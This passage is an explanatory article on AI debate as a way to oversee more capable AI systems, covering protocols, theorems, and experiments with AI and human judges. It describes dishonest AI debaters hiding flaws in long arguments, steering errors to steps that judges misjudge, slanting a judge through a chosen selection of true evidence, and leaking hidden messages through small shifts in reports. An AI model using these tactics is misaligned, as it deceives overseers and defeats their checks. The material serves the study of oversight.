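However, the number of bits is a crude measure of human effort. A person can check a logic gate in seconds, but the last disputed step of a debate about medical research might be whether a trial excluded the right patients, which could take much longer to judge.

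### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

In the example, Bob finds the wrong gate by recomputing all 999,999 of them, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The theorem about PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge needs when that power is limited. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can sometimes produce a long argument with a hidden flaw. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to name the faulty step, so the judge has no step to check.

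In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove part of this problem by ruling out fragile arguments. In their example, Alice is an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Suppose there are 99 published papers on the subject, and everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of them are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the assumption is in fact unjustified, she is wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of them at least 26% of the time. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one error is enough to reverse the conclusion, and a random pick may find it only 2% of the time.

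Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this fragility. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 4. For 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. For an argument with 99 steps that all have to be correct, ρ is 99.

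The protocol has four steps:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues with that sub-claim as the new question.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim directly.

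If Alice's answer is wrong, the false sub-claims in the list have a weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, and reaches a false final claim after d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows what this means for three rounds.

| Alice's argument in each round | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
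|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all of them have to be | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

If each of three rounds splits a claim into 99 sub-claims, there are 970,299 possible final claims. For a sturdy argument, a human can make 191 spot checks instead of checking them all. For the most fragile argument, checking every claim in order would take less work than spot-checking.

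Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. A method that is right 95% of the time needs about 50 judgments in the first row and more than 100,000 in the second, counting both the judge's and those Bob consults. An earlier protocol needs only one judgment from the human judge, but its debaters have to work through the entire list.

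The new protocol also has an advantage as a training method, because honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The previous protocol for such problems guaranteed this only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues consider the limit on ρ natural, because one should distrust an argument that rests on fuzzy human judgments and fails if a single one is wrong. But many claims that matter for oversight have this form. For example, "This program has no security flaw" is false if any part of the program has one, so somebody still has to find the flaw. Cross-examination of the million gates works because a computer can check them all, not because the argument could survive an error in one.

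### When the judge is wrong about the last step

Both protocols assume that the judge never misjudges the one remaining step. If the judge wrongly rejects one correct claim in 100, an honest Alice who has to win all 191 debates in the first row would fail 85% of the time. Developers could reduce such random errors by having several people check each rejected claim.

Extra checks don't remove consistent errors. If people reliably misjudge one step in a million, a random spot check would almost never land on that step. But in cross-examination, Alice decides where to put the error, and a debater trained to win will learn to put it where judges go wrong. Bob can correctly identify that step and still lose. Debate therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the steps a dishonest debater would choose, which can be far below the judge's average. One possible safeguard is for the protocol to return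 "uncertain" when a debate ends in questions unlike those people have a good record of answering.

### How true statements can slant what a judge learns

A debater can also win with the right answer and true statements while influencing what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater named Alice can prove it in many ways. If Alice also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, she can choose evidence that points to it. Her choice among true statements conveys information, as a teacher's choice of examples does.

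Holland and colleagues calculate how much a debater could convey in this way in an existing protocol for computations with random steps. In each of T rounds, Alice reports the probability that the next step comes out as 1, and Bob can object if the report seems too far off. To send a hidden one-bit message, Alice shifts every report by a small amount Δ, upward for one message and downward for the other. The permitted error is on the order of 1/d, where d grows with the effect that small errors have on the final result. They prove that Alice's chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ stays below 1/(16d). The information the judge receives about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge has all of it.

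The leak is slow. In the most favorable case the theorem covers, d is 150, so Alice can shift each report by at most about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly 6 million rounds. The calculation therefore matters more for long automated debates than for debates a person would read in full.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by also letting Bob object to the average error over the last W rounds. This exposes shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window of 256 rounds is enough to catch the largest shift that previously went unpunished. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, and one who shifts the reports by that much wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more checking, and smaller shifts still go undetected. The remedy also depends on each report having a correct value to compare it with. In the bridge example,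 every statement is true, but the selection of evidence has no such value.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of debate using only AI models. A proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers. The judge saw the full problem and solution. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

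Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns of the table show how often, when the judge's verdict was right, it had verified the solution itself instead of only summarizing what the others said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge verifies, no critic | Judge verifies, with critic |
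|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairs and had no significant effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that only the successful pairs met: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. A judge who accepts Bob's claim that a gate is wrong without checking it skips the last step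 of cross-examination, so the theory's guarantee no longer applies.

In the successful pairs, the judges' rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, its verdicts matched those from full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. Cross-examination is similarly short, with one solution, one objection and one check.

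Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions also tend to correlate with general ability, and *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary by the same researchers, instead describes the result as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3. The experiment tested only the quality of the verdicts and didn't train a model on them.

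### Whether critiques help people

The evidence from human judges is older and more mixed. Elasky and colleagues cite two OpenAI studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (2022) and in code written by AI models (2024). The critics also reported flaws that didn't exist. In the earlier study, larger models were better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticize. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025 and found that debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system. In all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

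*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reports that human judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but in only one domain. Most of the favorable experiments used questions about a text that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrinks when judges can read the text, which suggests that the debaters had mainly been supplying missing evidence. Two studies from 2022 found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

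*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on subjects they already had strong opinions about. Judges with mainstream or skeptical views assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with help from either one AI adviser or two on opposite sides. Accuracy was 4% to 10% higher with two advisers. Judges with mainstream views gained as much as 15.2% on claims about COVID-19. Skeptics whose initial assessment was wrong gained 4.7%, so debate helped least where the judge's prior beliefs were the main obstacle.

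Critiques can save a lot of time even if they leave accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example of a company with a million AI agents, each transcript that an AI auditor flagged took ten hours to check, for a total of more than 500,000 hours. If the auditor also cited a passage as proof for each flag, and a person could check that passage in six minutes, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours. Misbehavior that the auditor missed would still go undetected. The time saving also depends on the passages making sense on their own, which many of the excerpts in METR's investigation did not.

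### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warnings about advanced AI (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. Yudkowsky opened by arguing that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align AI systems far more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist of the organization Resolution, signaled strong disagreement.

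Theorems about debate can't settle this disagreement. They describe what a judge can check once developers have trained capable debaters, chosen a sound protocol and found judges who are reliable on the final step. Yudkowsky doubts that institutions will get that far, and the theorems don't address whether companies and governments can do so under competitive pressure. Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he doesn't endorse the current pace either. He answered "Now" when 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, asked when the right time to slow down would be.

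In comments on an online forum, Irving also says that the task itself must be stable, which corresponds to a low ρ, and that Alice must know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Without the second condition, one could rewrite a problem in a mathematical form that offers plenty of independent evidence in principle, even though a real debater could compute none of it.

Irving thinks recent oversight studies are too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke the problem. The study by Elasky and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because its proposers argued for their own solutions and nobody had trained them to hide a flaw.
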